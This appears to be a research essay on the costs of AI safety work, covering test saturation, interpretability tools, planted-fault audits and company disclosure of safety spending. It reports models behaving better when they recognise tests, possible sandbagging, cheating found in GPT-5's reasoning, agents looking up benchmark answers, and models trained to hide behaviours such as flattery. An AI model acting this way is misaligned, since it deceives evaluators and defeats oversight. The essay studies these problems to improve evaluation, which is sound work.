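METR's own suite shows how quickly replacement tests become too easy. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) reports that METR enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228 in January 2026 and increased the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers the period to February, already calls the enlarged suite nearly saturated. Claude Opus 4.6 completed more than 80% of the tasks. METR estimated the model's time horizon at 12 hours, but the upper end of the range was 60 hours because too few tasks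 were hard enough to show where it began to fail. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The November update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones.

The yearly cost of a test suite depends on how long it lasts. A suite that costs $1 million and lasts two years costs $500,000 a year. If the next suite also costs $1 million but lasts only six months, testing costs $2 million a year. Even if experience halved the cost of making the second suite, testing would still cost $1 million a year, twice the original amount.

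Evaluation methods, like test questions, can become less useful over time. METR had measured how much AI speeds up programmers by comparing their work with and without it. In the follow-up study, some programmers declined to take part or withheld certain tasks because they expected AI to speed up that work. Many also ran agents on several tasks at once, which made the time spent on each task hard to interpret. METR judged the method unreliable and began looking for alternatives.

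A developer can avoid the effort of building a new test by accepting weaker evidence. The METR employee's essay describes how Claude Opus 4.6 saturated the tests Anthropic had used to rule out a higher level of risk. Anthropic then relied on a survey that asked 16 of its own researchers whether the model could fully replace an entry-level remote researcher, and they said no. A survey like this takes much less effort than creating 50 new tasks with human baselines, but it provides less assurance, especially to people outside the company.

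### Models that know they are being tested

Tests can become too easy over time, and even a difficult test can be misleading if the model recognizes it. METR reports that models typically recognize when they are being tested, and that they can and do behave better as a result. It therefore considers it easier to sample a model's behavior with tools such as Petri than to work out whether the model would behave the same way outside the test.

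Faults can take much more effort to find when a model recognises tests. Suppose a model misbehaves in 4% of realistic situations but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises half the tests, evaluators see misconduct in 2% of runs. If the next model has the same tendency but recognises 90% of the tests, they see it in 0.4%. The new model looks five times safer, and finding each fault takes five times as many runs, although only its ability to recognise tests has changed. An increase in effort per fault can therefore mean that the model is safer, that the team is less efficient, or that the model recognises more tests.

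Even if evaluators could tell which runs the model had recognised as tests, they would need five times as many runs to get the same number of useful ones, and in practice they can't always tell. METR is considering highly realistic simulations but is unsure whether they are feasible. It is also exploring probes and monitors that detect when a model is thinking about being tested, and may look at how companies could track misconduct in real use.

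A related problem with tests of ability is that a model could deliberately do badly. When METR evaluated GPT-5, it used an AI system to review the model's reasoning. The review helped METR conclude that the model probably wasn't holding back, and it also caught many cases of cheating. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), OpenAI's answers to a new checklist gave METR more confidence that its measurements weren't misleading. METR expected that extending this approach to more capable models would take considerable work. The checklist and the review restored some of the confidence that a simpler test alone might once have provided.

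### How much shared tools can save

Shared software removes work that every team would otherwise repeat. AISI has released Inspect Cyber, which builds on its general testing tool Inspect, so that others can create and run tests of agents' hacking abilities. Kapoor and colleagues give a rough idea of how much time such tools save. Before they built their shared system, setting up one benchmark could take a person a week, and afterwards it took hours. Running the tests on hundreds of machines at once also cut the wait from weeks to hours, although it didn't reduce the amount of computing needed.

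If setting up a benchmark took a 40-hour week before the shared system and four hours with it, a team setting up nine benchmarks would save about 320 hours. That is a tenth of the 3,200 hours needed for human baselines on 50 long tasks, so ten teams would together save as much time as one set of baselines takes. Teams could also share the baselines, which would spread the largest part of the work across everyone who used the tasks.

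*EarlyEval* also reduces the effort of testing by predicting whether an agent will succeed before it has finished. Evaluators can then stop many runs early with little effect on the agents' rankings. This works best for comparing ordinary performance, since an evaluator looking for rare misconduct may need to see how each run ends.

AISI has the clearest example of practice reducing the resources a test needs. Its staff spent two weeks improving the instructions and tools they gave a leading model for cybersecurity tasks. The model could then reach a 25% success rate with about 13% of the tokens that a basic setup needed. This is what we would expect from learning by doing, although two weeks of work on one model can't establish a learning rate. AISI also had a reason to use the saved tokens, because it wanted to know the most the model could do. With a full budget, the improved setup raised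 the score by nearly ten percentage points.

Sharing tests can make them become less useful sooner. Some of the agents in Kapoor and colleagues' study found a benchmark on Hugging Face and looked up the answers. METR keeps its tasks private and requires the companies that run open models on its behalf to retain no data, which limits its choice of supplier and makes tests more work to set up. OpenAI published most of its monitorability datasets but withheld some that relied on private or restricted data. Evaluators can avoid part of this problem by sharing the software and keeping the questions secret, but then each group has to produce its own questions.

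## The cost of interpretability tools

A model that recognises a test may behave well only until the test is over, which is one reason to examine its activations as well as its answers. To do this, a developer first has to build an interpretability tool for the model, then spend computing power and staff time on each question it asks with the tool. A tool that costs $100,000 to build adds $10,000 to the cost of each question if the developer asks ten, but only $10 if it asks 10,000.

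Probes are cheap to build and run, so developers can use them on live traffic. But a developer has to know what to look for before training one. Sparse autoencoders cost far more to build, but they may reveal something nobody had thought to look for.

### Sparse autoencoders

Individual neurons in a language model are hard to interpret because many of them respond to several unrelated things. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) gives a common explanation, which is that models represent more concepts than a layer has dimensions, so the concepts have to overlap. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to separate them. It rewrites the activations at one point in the model as a combination of a few "features" from a large dictionary:

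f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Here x is the list of activations, f gives the strength of each feature, and x̂ is the autoencoder's attempt to rebuild x from those features. The W and b terms are numbers that the autoencoder learns, and σ sets weak features to zero. Training minimises

‖x - x̂‖² + λ × (number of active features)

The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction, and the second penalises using many features at once. Researchers then read the texts that activate a feature most strongly and give the feature a label, such as "Texas".

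The dictionary applies to only one point in one model. A new model learns its own internal patterns, and its list of activations may have a different length, so the old "Texas" feature may not correspond to anything in it. A developer that wants to study every layer needs a large set of autoencoders for each new model.

### Gemma Scope and its successor

Google DeepMind built such a set for its open Gemma 2 models, which Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) describe in *Gemma Scope*. The main release had more than 400 autoencoders. Producing it took more than 12 times as much computing power as InstructGPT's reinforcement learning. It also took over 20% of the computing power used to train GPT-3, even though the largest Gemma 2 model is less than a sixth the size of GPT-3.

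Storage was also a problem. The activations for 8 billion tokens, recorded at one point in one layer of the 9-billion-parameter model, took up about 110 terabytes, and the team recorded three points in each of 42 layers. The team kept them because storing them for 10 to 100 days typically cost at most a tenth as much as regenerating them.

Gemma Scope 2 followed in 2025 for the Gemma 3 models. The table combines details from *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) with Google DeepMind's storage and parameter totals, as quoted in Open Source For You's *Google DeepMind Open Sources Gemma Scope 2*.

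| | Gemma Scope | Gemma Scope 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Models with every layer covered | 2.6 and 9 billion parameters | Five, from 270 million to 27 billion |
| Combined size of those models | 11.6 billion parameters | 44 billion |
| Size of the tools | Hundreds of billions of parameters | Over 1 trillion |
| Data stored | About 23 petabytes | About 110 petabytes |

The second set of tools has more than 20 times as many parameters as the models it covers. Storage per billion parameters covered rose from about 1.9 petabytes in the first set to 2.5 in the second. The first set also covered three layers of a 27-billion-parameter model, while the second added many tools that span several layers and a version of every tool for the chat models. Because the contents differ, the totals don't show whether the same tool now needs fewer resources.

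The second project benefited from the first because McDougall and colleagues largely kept the earlier training method, including the learning rate. They also shortened training by starting the tools for chat models from those for the base models, and the multi-layer tools from single-layer ones.

Another reduction in computing came from skipping calculations for inactive features. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) had estimated that this could in principle cut the computing for one kind of multi-layer tool by a factor of up to half the number of layers, or 13 for a 26-layer model. Anthropic had not implemented the idea, but Google DeepMind did so by adapting another researcher's code. This reduction therefore came at least as much from shared knowledge as from the team's own practice.

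Larger models need more expensive tools. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that one training run for a multi-layer tool would take about 210 H100-hours for the smallest Gemma 2 model and 3,844 for the 9-billion-parameter one, or $420 and $7,700 at $2 an hour. The cost rises 18-fold for a model about 3.5 times as large, but a factor of 7.5 comes from using more features and more training text. Nobody can say whether the larger model's tool needs these additions to be as good as the smaller model's, because, as McDougall and colleagues acknowledge, researchers have not agreed on a reliable measure of an autoencoder's quality.

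### Analyst hours

The multi-layer tool in these estimates is a cross-layer transcoder, which learns to reproduce what a model's neurons compute, using features that are easier to interpret. Anthropic uses it for circuit tracing, which aims to show how features combine to produce an answer. For each prompt, software draws a graph of the features that contributed to the model's next word and the connections between them. An analyst then groups related features and works out what each group does.

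In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the attribution graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento", which is good evidence that it had used Texas as an intermediate step.

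When the method worked, the overall picture was usually clear within one to two hours, though checking it could take longer. But the researchers got satisfying insight from only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. If the failures took as long, each useful explanation took four to eight hours of work, which would cost $600 to $1,200 at $150 an hour. Even the successful explanations covered only a small fraction of what the model was doing.

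Anthropic reported that understanding a circuit took a few hours even for prompts of tens of words. If the work grew in proportion to length, a 5,000-word chain of reasoning would take a hundred times as long as a 50-word prompt, or several hundred hours.

By 2026, language models could do much of the grouping. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, had GPT-5 mini describe each feature from five texts that activate it, sort the descriptions into groups, and then merge or correct the groups. This cost about $0.05 for a small graph and $0.60 for a large one, compared with one to two hours of a researcher's time. On 100 questions like the one about Dallas, the method found the intermediate step 97 times. Suppressing the features it found made the correct answer less likely.

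The price of grouping features has therefore fallen by a factor of hundreds or thousands, but the price of a new discovery has fallen by less. In the capitals task, researchers already knew what to look for. They also knew the internal structure of the arithmetic task, but the automated labels were too coarse to capture it. Patel and colleagues then tried an open-ended search of 1,000 graphs from Wikipedia sentences. A second model picked ten for people to review, and two were interesting. At $0.05 per graph, the grouping cost about $25 for each interesting result, excluding the cost of the second model and the reviewers' time.

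Practice at circuit tracing may explain little of this saving. GPT-5 mini is a general-purpose model that anyone can pay to use, and Patel and colleagues tested their method on a model with only about 2 billion parameters. Experience did contribute to the tools they used. For example, Lindsey and colleagues found that the raw graphs were of little use until Anthropic built a good interface for exploring them.

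When analysis is cheaper, the cost of building the tool makes up a larger share of the total. The table gives the average cost per question, assuming a $7,700 transcoder and either 1.5 hours of work at $150 an hour or $0.60 of automated grouping. It excludes the cost of the computing needed to draw the graphs.

| Questions asked | Analysis by hand | Automated analysis |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | $995 | $771 |
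| 100 | $302 | $78 |
| 1,000 | $233 | $8 |

Automation reduces the cost by less than a quarter if a developer asks ten questions, and by 96% if it asks a thousand. A developer that replaces its models every few months may not ask a thousand questions before it needs a new transcoder.

### Reusing a tool, or doing without it

Sharing tools spreads the cost of building them over more users. Patel and colleagues at Stanford did not have to train any transcoders because Google DeepMind had released a set with Gemma Scope. They also used an open library to draw the graphs. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit-tracing tools* had used the same transcoders for its Gemma graphs. A newcomer can therefore study a Gemma model cheaply without experience building such tools, but a company with its own secret model still has to train transcoders for it.

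Tools can also carry over between versions of one model. Lieberum and colleagues tested autoencoders from the base version of Gemma 2 9B on its chat version. They replaced the chat model's activations with the autoencoders' reconstructions and measured how much worse it became at predicting text. Its predictions worsened only slightly more than with autoencoders trained on the chat version. The base version's autoencoders did less well when the reconstructions were compared directly with the original activations, perhaps because chat training adds some features that matter little for predicting the next word. Reusing autoencoders in this way saves money within one generation of models, but a learning curve across generations would require savings on the next one too.

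Other researchers have tried to train fewer components. *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B* describes an interim method that places autoencoders at intervals instead of in every layer. *ADAG* (2026) automates circuit tracing using the model's own neurons, so it does not require training a transcoder. If neurons prove good enough for most questions, the largest cost of building these tools will disappear, and much of developers' experience in training autoencoders will lose its value.

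### Finding planted faults

Researchers can test whether a tool helps people find problems by training a fault into a model and asking someone else to find it. In one exercise, three of four human teams discovered a model's hidden objective. People can't repeat the exercise once they know the answer, so *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) used an AI investigator instead.

The researchers trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering users or favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and not to confess to it. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could write up to 25,000 tokens before making ten guesses at the behavior, and succeeded if any guess was right. It investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools.

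Dividing 25,000 by the success rate gives the number of tokens the investigator wrote for each success.

| Tools added to ordinary chat | Success rate | Tokens per success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.5% | 70,000 |
| Records from Petri, the automated auditor | 30.9% | 81,000 |
| Steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% | 112,000 |
| Another model writes openings for the target to continue | 58.0% | 43,000 |

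The last tool performed best of those tested, and it doesn't need access to the model's activations. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any type of model, though they are much more expensive to build. The token counts leave out that expense and the helper model's work, so they understate the total cost.

Some successes don't show up in the averages. In one group of models that were sceptical of AI regulation, the investigator found the fault in one of 16 runs using chat alone, or once per 400,000 tokens. With autoencoders it succeeded in eight runs, or once per 50,000 tokens. But two tools that work only through prompts each succeeded in 15 runs, or once per 27,000 tokens.

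Part of the problem was that the investigator used the autoencoders badly. For a model that cheated on programming tests, the autoencoders revealed features for the format of competitive programming problems, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues had already had to filter the output several times to make it usable. Practice could plausibly reduce this work by teaching developers which features to show an investigator and how to follow them up.

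Autoencoders could still be useful for audits despite these results. Sheshadri and colleagues used one set of autoencoders, which Goodfire had trained for the ordinary version of Llama, on all 56 altered versions. A set trained on each version might have done better. Narrowly planted faults may also differ from faults that arise in normal training. But after two generations of Gemma Scope, McDougall and colleagues still list comparing autoencoders with simple baselines on practical tasks as an open problem.

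### A constant unit of output

These costs can't be combined into a series that would show a learning rate. The two Gemma Scope releases contain different tools, and Anthropic's figure in hours and Patel and colleagues' figure in cents cover work on different models and questions. The cost of finding a planted fault would be a better measure. A developer could keep the planted faults, the number of guesses and the required success rate the same in every test, then record everything it spends to reach that rate, including its share of the cost of building each tool.

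The developer would also have to plant the faults the same way each year. The investigator's average success rate across tools was 51.3% on the easiest type of model and 22.2% on the hardest, though every type had the same 14 behaviors. Switching from the easiest type to the hardest would therefore more than double the tokens per success, even if the auditors were just as skilled. The developer would also need new faults of similar difficulty each year, because auditors could learn the old answers.

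A better investigator would also lower the cost. To separate its effect from that of better tools, the developer could run last year's and this year's investigators with each year's tools. The difference in cost between the two years' tools with the same investigator would measure how much the tools had improved, and some of that improvement might come from practice.

The test should include some models with no planted fault. An investigator that always makes ten guesses will report faults in a sound model as readily as in a faulty one, and in a real audit somebody has to check every report. A tool that finds faults with half as many tokens but produces three times as many false reports could easily make the audit more expensive.

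## What developers disclose and what a measurement would need

Developers publish far more about how they test their models than about what the testing costs. Even if a developer ran the same planted-fault test every year and recorded what it spent, outsiders would see the costs only if the developer published them. Developers do release unit costs when those costs help demonstrate a model's abilities. For example, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) cites a report that Anthropic's Mythos found and exploited unknown software vulnerabilities, with some runs costing less than $50.

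### Company accounts

Companies reveal the most about their spending when they sell shares to the public. Denain and Wu call the documents filed for these sales their best source so far on what AI companies spend on computing. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October, gives the company's public benefit purpose as the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI, so an investor might ask how much of the research budget goes toward making that work responsible.

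EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) gives a single figure for Anthropic's computing and infrastructure expense in the first half of 2026, up from $2.334 billion a year earlier, but doesn't list a separate amount for safety. American accounting rules require a company to disclose its total research and development expense but not to break it down by purpose.

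The wording of a share-sale document is also a poor guide to safety costs. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks Anthropic is downplaying its willingness to pay real costs for safety. A company that wants investors has a reason to make safety look cheap to them, but it also has a reason to make safety look expensive to regulators.

Safety spending can fall as a share of revenue even if alignment work becomes no more efficient. Suppose Anthropic had always spent 4% of its computing budget on safety. Josh You (2026), in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, reports that the company spent $433 million on computing and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Its spending on safety computing would have grown from $17 million a year to an annual rate of about $1.6 billion. Parekh (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1, more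 on “Mo’ Money & Mo’ Problems”*, calculates that computing and infrastructure cost $2.51 per dollar of revenue in early 2025 and 48 cents by the second quarter of 2026. Over that period, safety computing would have fallen from 10 cents per dollar of revenue to 2 cents.

Epoch AI has broken down the spending of three companies as finely as the public data allow, but the breakdown has no separate category for safety. Research computing took about 42% of Anthropic's expenses in 2025, 45% of MiniMax's in the first nine months of that year and 59% of Z.ai's in the first half. The other categories are inference, staff and a remainder, though Anthropic's staff costs are combined with the remainder.

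### OpenAI's two 20% figures

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a Superalignment team to work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, after the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the team, that the team never received the promised share and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests.

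The pledge was also smaller than it sounded, because it was a fifth of the computing capacity OpenAI had "secured" as of 2023. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), OpenAI disclosed that it used 0.2 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. A fifth of the first figure is 0.04 gigawatts, or about 2% of the second. "Secured" may have included chips that OpenAI had ordered but not received, which would make the promise larger. OpenAI could have settled the matter by publishing how many GPU-hours it promised and, later, how many it delivered.

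OpenAI's later 20% figure is the overhead of its expanded monitoring, but the company did not disclose what share of its computing it monitors, as The Next Web notes. Monitoring adds 2% to OpenAI's total computing if the monitored work uses a tenth of that total, and 10% if it uses half. The figure also excludes delays. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks while it strengthened its research systems, and it put its largest planned training run on hold.

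### Public scorecards

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, grades nine AI companies on 37 indicators of safety practice. In the Summer 2026 edition, Anthropic came first with a C+. Thirty-five of the indicators were also in the previous edition, so the index is useful for tracking practices over time. But the indicators cover things like the quality of a company's risk assessments and its protection of whistleblowers, and none covers spending or staff time.

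The institute also sends companies a survey to fill gaps in the public record. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered the 2026 version. Of its 34 questions, 16 are about whistleblowing, six about external testing before release, three about internal use of models, and nine about safety practices, frameworks and teams. A question about hours or computing would fit naturally in the last group, and adding it would take little effort because five companies already fill in the form.

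Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) uses 100 indicators to measure how much developers disclose. The mean score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025, but the two scores aren't directly comparable because the editions measured different things. Stanford changed the indicators for the first time and made several of them harder to satisfy. It also added four companies, which scored 32, 26, 14 and 14. Without them the 2025 mean would have been about 50, so they account for roughly half of the 17-point fall.

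Of the companies Stanford contacted, 74% agreed to prepare a transparency report in 2024, compared with 30% in 2025. Anthropic and Mistral prepared their own reports in 2024, but Stanford's team had to collect their information itself in 2025. Six companies, including OpenAI and Google, got no points for basic information about their models, a category that includes the model sizes needed to measure learning.

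### What the law asks for

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and describe the role of outside evaluators. They must report serious safety incidents to the state. A developer can comply with the law without disclosing staff time or safety spending.

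The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, comes closer. Its documentation form has fields for the computing power, time and energy used to train a model. These are totals for the whole model, so they have the most extreme form of the joint-cost problem. The code's safety chapter calls for companies to give their risk staff adequate people, money and computing, and to describe the resources that model evaluators received. That description goes to the EU's AI Office, not to the public. The code doesn't prescribe a unit, so one company could report GPU-hours while another gives only a written description.

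Delaware law also requires Anthropic, as a public benefit corporation, to report to its stockholders at least every two years on how it has promoted its public benefit. The report must include factual information, and the board chooses the standards for measuring that benefit. Anthropic could therefore adopt the cost of reaching a fixed safety target as one of its measures without any new law.

### Estimates from outside

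Without cost data, people have counted other things, such as publications. In *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Finke (2026) collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index, then used a language model to classify each as safety work or not based on its title. The share of safety work was rising at OpenAI and clearly falling at Anthropic.

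Readers of the forum version of Finke's article found two serious problems. The count missed a separate site where Anthropic publishes much of its alignment work, which could account for some of the decline. Companies also keep most of their research on improving language models secret, so the published share is weak evidence of the actual one. Finke acknowledges a third problem, that a two-year project and a short post each count as one item. Even an accurate count would measure only output, not the resources used to produce it. If a company published twice as many safety papers, its researchers might have become more efficient, or it might have hired twice as many researchers.

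Job advertisements are a closer measure of spending. Denain and Hutcheson (2026), in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, found that research made up 12% of open positions at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI, but those figures include research of every kind. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours lists 39 open roles at Anthropic and 28 at Google DeepMind in safety, policy and security combined. One advertisement may also lead to ten hires or none, as Denain and Hutcheson point out. Most contractors don't appear in the advertisements. xAI was advertising 27 jobs in human data, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had no dedicated labelling jobs.

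Counting the people already employed would avoid some of these problems. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, roughly estimated that everyone working on AI safety might fit on one transatlantic flight. Headcounts are a reasonable way to argue that companies neglect safety, but they are becoming a worse measure of effort. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* lists a finding that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at public prices, had recently been doubling about every month. If agents take over test writing, a safety team could do more work every year without growing.

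Epoch AI's estimates of total computing capacity are the most careful of these substitutes. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025 at the equivalent of 1.74 million H100 chips, with a 90% range of 1.25 million to 2.19 million. A second method, based on spending, gives 1.64 million. The estimates are precise enough to show that OpenAI is growing very fast, but not to show how much of the total goes to safety. If safety took 4% of the capacity, that would be about 70,000 chips, and the 90% range is more than 13 times as wide as that. For Anthropic, Epoch AI's evidence conflicts even on total capacity. Anthropic spent about 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud computing in 2025, but an OpenAI memo implied that Anthropic had about three-quarters as much capacity.

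### Logging computing by purpose

Dean and Larsen, two of the researchers behind the *AI 2027* scenario, proposed in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (November 2026) that companies publish what they use their computing power for. They want this to help verify a slowdown in AI development, in which companies would shift chips away from making models more capable.

Each company would keep a database of every job that runs on its chips. An entry would record the GPU-hours, the type of chip, the time and the person or account responsible, along with details that depend on the job. For research, these include the code and datasets. For a monitor, they include a link to the work it is monitoring. The company would convert all chips to a common unit, then use AI and human reviewers to classify the jobs. Dean and Larsen give this example of a result:

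| Use of computing | Share |
|---|---|
| Capabilities research and development | 64% |
| Serving customers | 19% |
| Serving customers, with the data later used in training | 2% |
| Safeguard classifiers | 4% |
| Non-capabilities research and development | 4% |
| Idle | 7% |

The company would publish such a breakdown, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimate of the error. It would also describe about 30 non-capabilities projects, chosen at random in proportion to the computing they used. An outside auditor would verify the disclosure, and the company would have to list any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve. Dean and Larsen suggest starting with the frameworks SB 53 already requires, then moving to financial reports or a dedicated regulation, where false statements would have more serious consequences.

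Random sampling takes little effort and can catch gross mislabelling. If a tenth of the computing labelled as non-capabilities work was really capabilities work, a random sample of 30 projects would miss it about 4% of the time. If the mislabelled share was 3%, a single disclosure of 30 projects would miss it 40% of the time, but six such disclosures would all miss it less than 1% of the time. These figures hold only if the project descriptions are honest. Dean and Larsen consider their basic method too weak to withstand a company that is trying to cheat, but they think additional measures could hold the error to about 6%.

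An error of that size is acceptable for detecting a slowdown like the one in their example, where capabilities work falls from 66% of computing to 20%, counting customer data that the company trains on. But the same error could hide any realistic change in alignment costs. If it is six percentage points of total computing, it is larger than either of the 4% categories.

The categories also don't match the costs of alignment. Dean and Larsen count work as capabilities research if it improves capabilities, even if it also improves safety. This rule is sensible for verifying a slowdown, because otherwise a company could continue almost any project by giving it a safety purpose. But the rule also counts RLHF as capabilities research, along with most other alignment training that makes a product better. The 4% for non-capabilities research would therefore leave out much of the development tax,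 and it might include work unrelated to safety.

Shares of computing can change for reasons unrelated to learning. In the example, safeguard classifiers use 4% of computing and serving customers uses 21%, so the overhead is about 19% if the classifiers check only customer traffic. In Dean and Larsen's example of a slowed-down company, the company uses 51% of its computing to serve customers. At the same overhead, its classifiers would need almost 10% of all computing. Someone who saw only the shares might conclude that the safeguards had become much less efficient.

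Most importantly, the disclosure would include no safety results. If the share for classifiers fell from 4% to 2%, readers couldn't tell whether the developer had built a better classifier, stopped checking half its traffic, or accepted more missed attacks. The disclosure would also omit staff hours and human labels, and its fortnightly totals wouldn't show which model the work was for.

The company's internal database would be much more useful than the published summary. Because each monitoring job links to the work it covers, an auditor could calculate overhead separately for each type of work. The entries also record how many tokens a monitor processed, and the total would be one measure of cumulative experience. A company that built the database to verify a slowdown would already have much of the computing data needed for a learning curve.

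### The smallest useful dataset

Estimating a learning curve takes fewer numbers than fully accounting for a company's computing, but those numbers must all describe the same task. The table lists what a developer would record for each model it releases.

| Field | What the developer records | The doubt it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Safety target and result | A fixed test, the tolerated failure rate, and the failure rate before and after alignment work | Did the cost fall because the model is less safe, or because it started out safer? |
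| False refusals | The share of a fixed set of harmless requests that the model or its safeguards refuse | Did the model pass by refusing more? |
| Staff hours | Time spent on training, testing and monitoring | Did people do more work to save computing? |
| Labels | The number bought, with human and AI labels counted separately | Did the work move to an outside supplier? |
| GPU-hours | Computing in a standard unit, including agents that do staff work | Did chips get cheaper, or did AI replace staff? |
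| Overhead | A monitor's computing as a percentage of the work it covers, and the share of all work covered | Did the cost move from development to use, or did coverage shrink? |
| Cumulative experience | Models aligned, labels collected and exchanges monitored to date | Did costs fall with practice, or only with time? |
| Method changes | What changed, and whether the idea came from inside the company | Did the team improve at the old method or adopt a new one? |
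| Rule for joint costs | The rule used, with earlier releases recalculated whenever it changes | Did spending fall, or did it move to another budget? |
| Model size | Size relative to the previous release | Did a change in size alter the amount of work? |

Leaving out one field can reverse the result. Suppose alignment training took 50,000 GPU-hours for one model and 40,000 for the next. At $2 per GPU-hour, the developer saved $20,000 on compute. But if its engineers spent 500 extra hours on that reduction, at $150 an hour, labor costs rose by $75,000 and the total rose by $55,000. And if false refusals tripled, the two models didn't meet the same target, so the difference in their costs is little evidence about learning.

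Resolving the doubt about the experience field would require records from several developers. Five developers with eight releases each would provide 40 rows. If they all released in the same eight quarters, the regression described earlier would estimate 14 numbers from those rows, plus the effects of any changes in method. That is feasible, but the estimated learning rate would probably have a wide margin of error.

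Developers tighten their safety targets, so they don't normally find out how much computing a new model would have needed to meet the old target. They could find out by testing the model at intervals during alignment training and recording how much computing they had used when it first met that target. Suppose the previous model needed 50,000 GPU-hours to reach a 1% failure rate. The new model reaches 1% after 30,000, and the developer continues to 80,000 to reach 0.1%. Total computing has risen by 60%, but the computing needed to reach the original target has fallen by 40%. The extra tests take some computing, but much less than aligning a second copy of the model to the old target. The method works only if training for the new target begins the same way as training for the old one would have.

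To keep the test questions secret, an outside group could hold them and run the same test on every company's models.

### Secrecy, attackers and paperwork

Companies would object that these records contain trade secrets. A rival could learn from them how many people work on safety, how large the models are and how much data a new method needs. Anthropic's share-sale filing already names its computing suppliers and how much money it has committed to each, according to Parekh. But a rival could learn more from how a company divides its research than from how much it spends on computing.

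Indexed figures would remove most of the problem. A developer could set its first release to 100 for cost, experience and model size, then publish only the changes. The regression would give the same learning rate, because dividing a developer's figures by their starting values changes only the constant k_i, which is estimated separately for each developer. But the experience index has to include work from before the first published release. A team that had already aligned 20 models and aligns one more should go from 100 to 105. If it started counting at the first published release, it would go from 100 to 200, and the regression would greatly underestimate how much it learned from each doubling. Indexing would also prevent anyone from comparing a new developer's costs with an experienced developer's in the same quarter.

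Disclosing some fields would help attackers more than disclosing others. An attacker has little use for the number of hours a red team worked, but could benefit from knowing that a developer monitors only a tenth of its agents, or that one kind of attack still succeeds 5% of the time. This may be why OpenAI doesn't disclose how much it monitors. Developers could withhold such figures until they have replaced the safeguard the figures describe. A year's delay wouldn't harm a study of learning, which needs old records anyway, but it would make the data less useful to a regulator deciding what to do about the current model. The figures could also still help attackers after the delay if the replacement had the same weakness.

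Companies could also reclassify their work to improve the numbers. A company can count ordinary product development as safety if the public rewards high safety spending, or move expensive safety work into the product budget if the public rewards falling costs. For Ai2's Tülu 3, the computing cost of alignment varied more than tenfold depending on the rule for what counted as alignment. Dean and Larsen worry that staff under this kind of pressure could misclassify work without anyone intending to deceive.

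No single rule for counting joint costs suits every purpose, so the best protection is to publish the total under two rules, one broad and one narrow, and keep both rules the same from year to year. If the broad total is steady while the narrow one falls, the company has probably moved costs between budgets or shifted its effort towards product work. Inspecting randomly chosen projects would help show which happened. The company also shouldn't be free to choose an easier safety test each year.

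The burden of reporting would come mostly from recording staff hours. Companies already track who is using their chips, but researchers rarely fill in timesheets. If 500 people each spent ten minutes a week recording what they worked on, it would take about 4,200 hours a year, or the work of two full-time employees. Team leaders could instead estimate each quarter how their team divided its time, which would be quicker but less accurate. Companies that claim the American tax credit for research already have to attribute wages to particular projects. Small developers may have nobody to spare for this, so a legal requirement could apply only to the largest companies, as most of SB 53 does.

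A confidential auditor could deal with several objections by collecting the raw records and publishing only the results. Economists have worked this way for decades with the US Census Bureau's data on individual companies. They analyse the records in secure facilities, and the bureau checks that their publications don't reveal any company's figures. An auditor could also compare newcomers with veterans, which indexed data wouldn't allow. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic is willing to host embedded evaluators without waiting for other companies, and such evaluators could collect the records.

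This would require outsiders to trust results they couldn't reproduce, and an auditor chosen and paid by the company would have a reason to accept its classifications. Unlike the usual audit of a single company, it would also require one auditor, or several using the same definitions, to see all the developers' records together. Auditors who each examined one company could confirm that its costs had fallen, but they couldn't tell how much of the fall had happened at all the developers at the same time.
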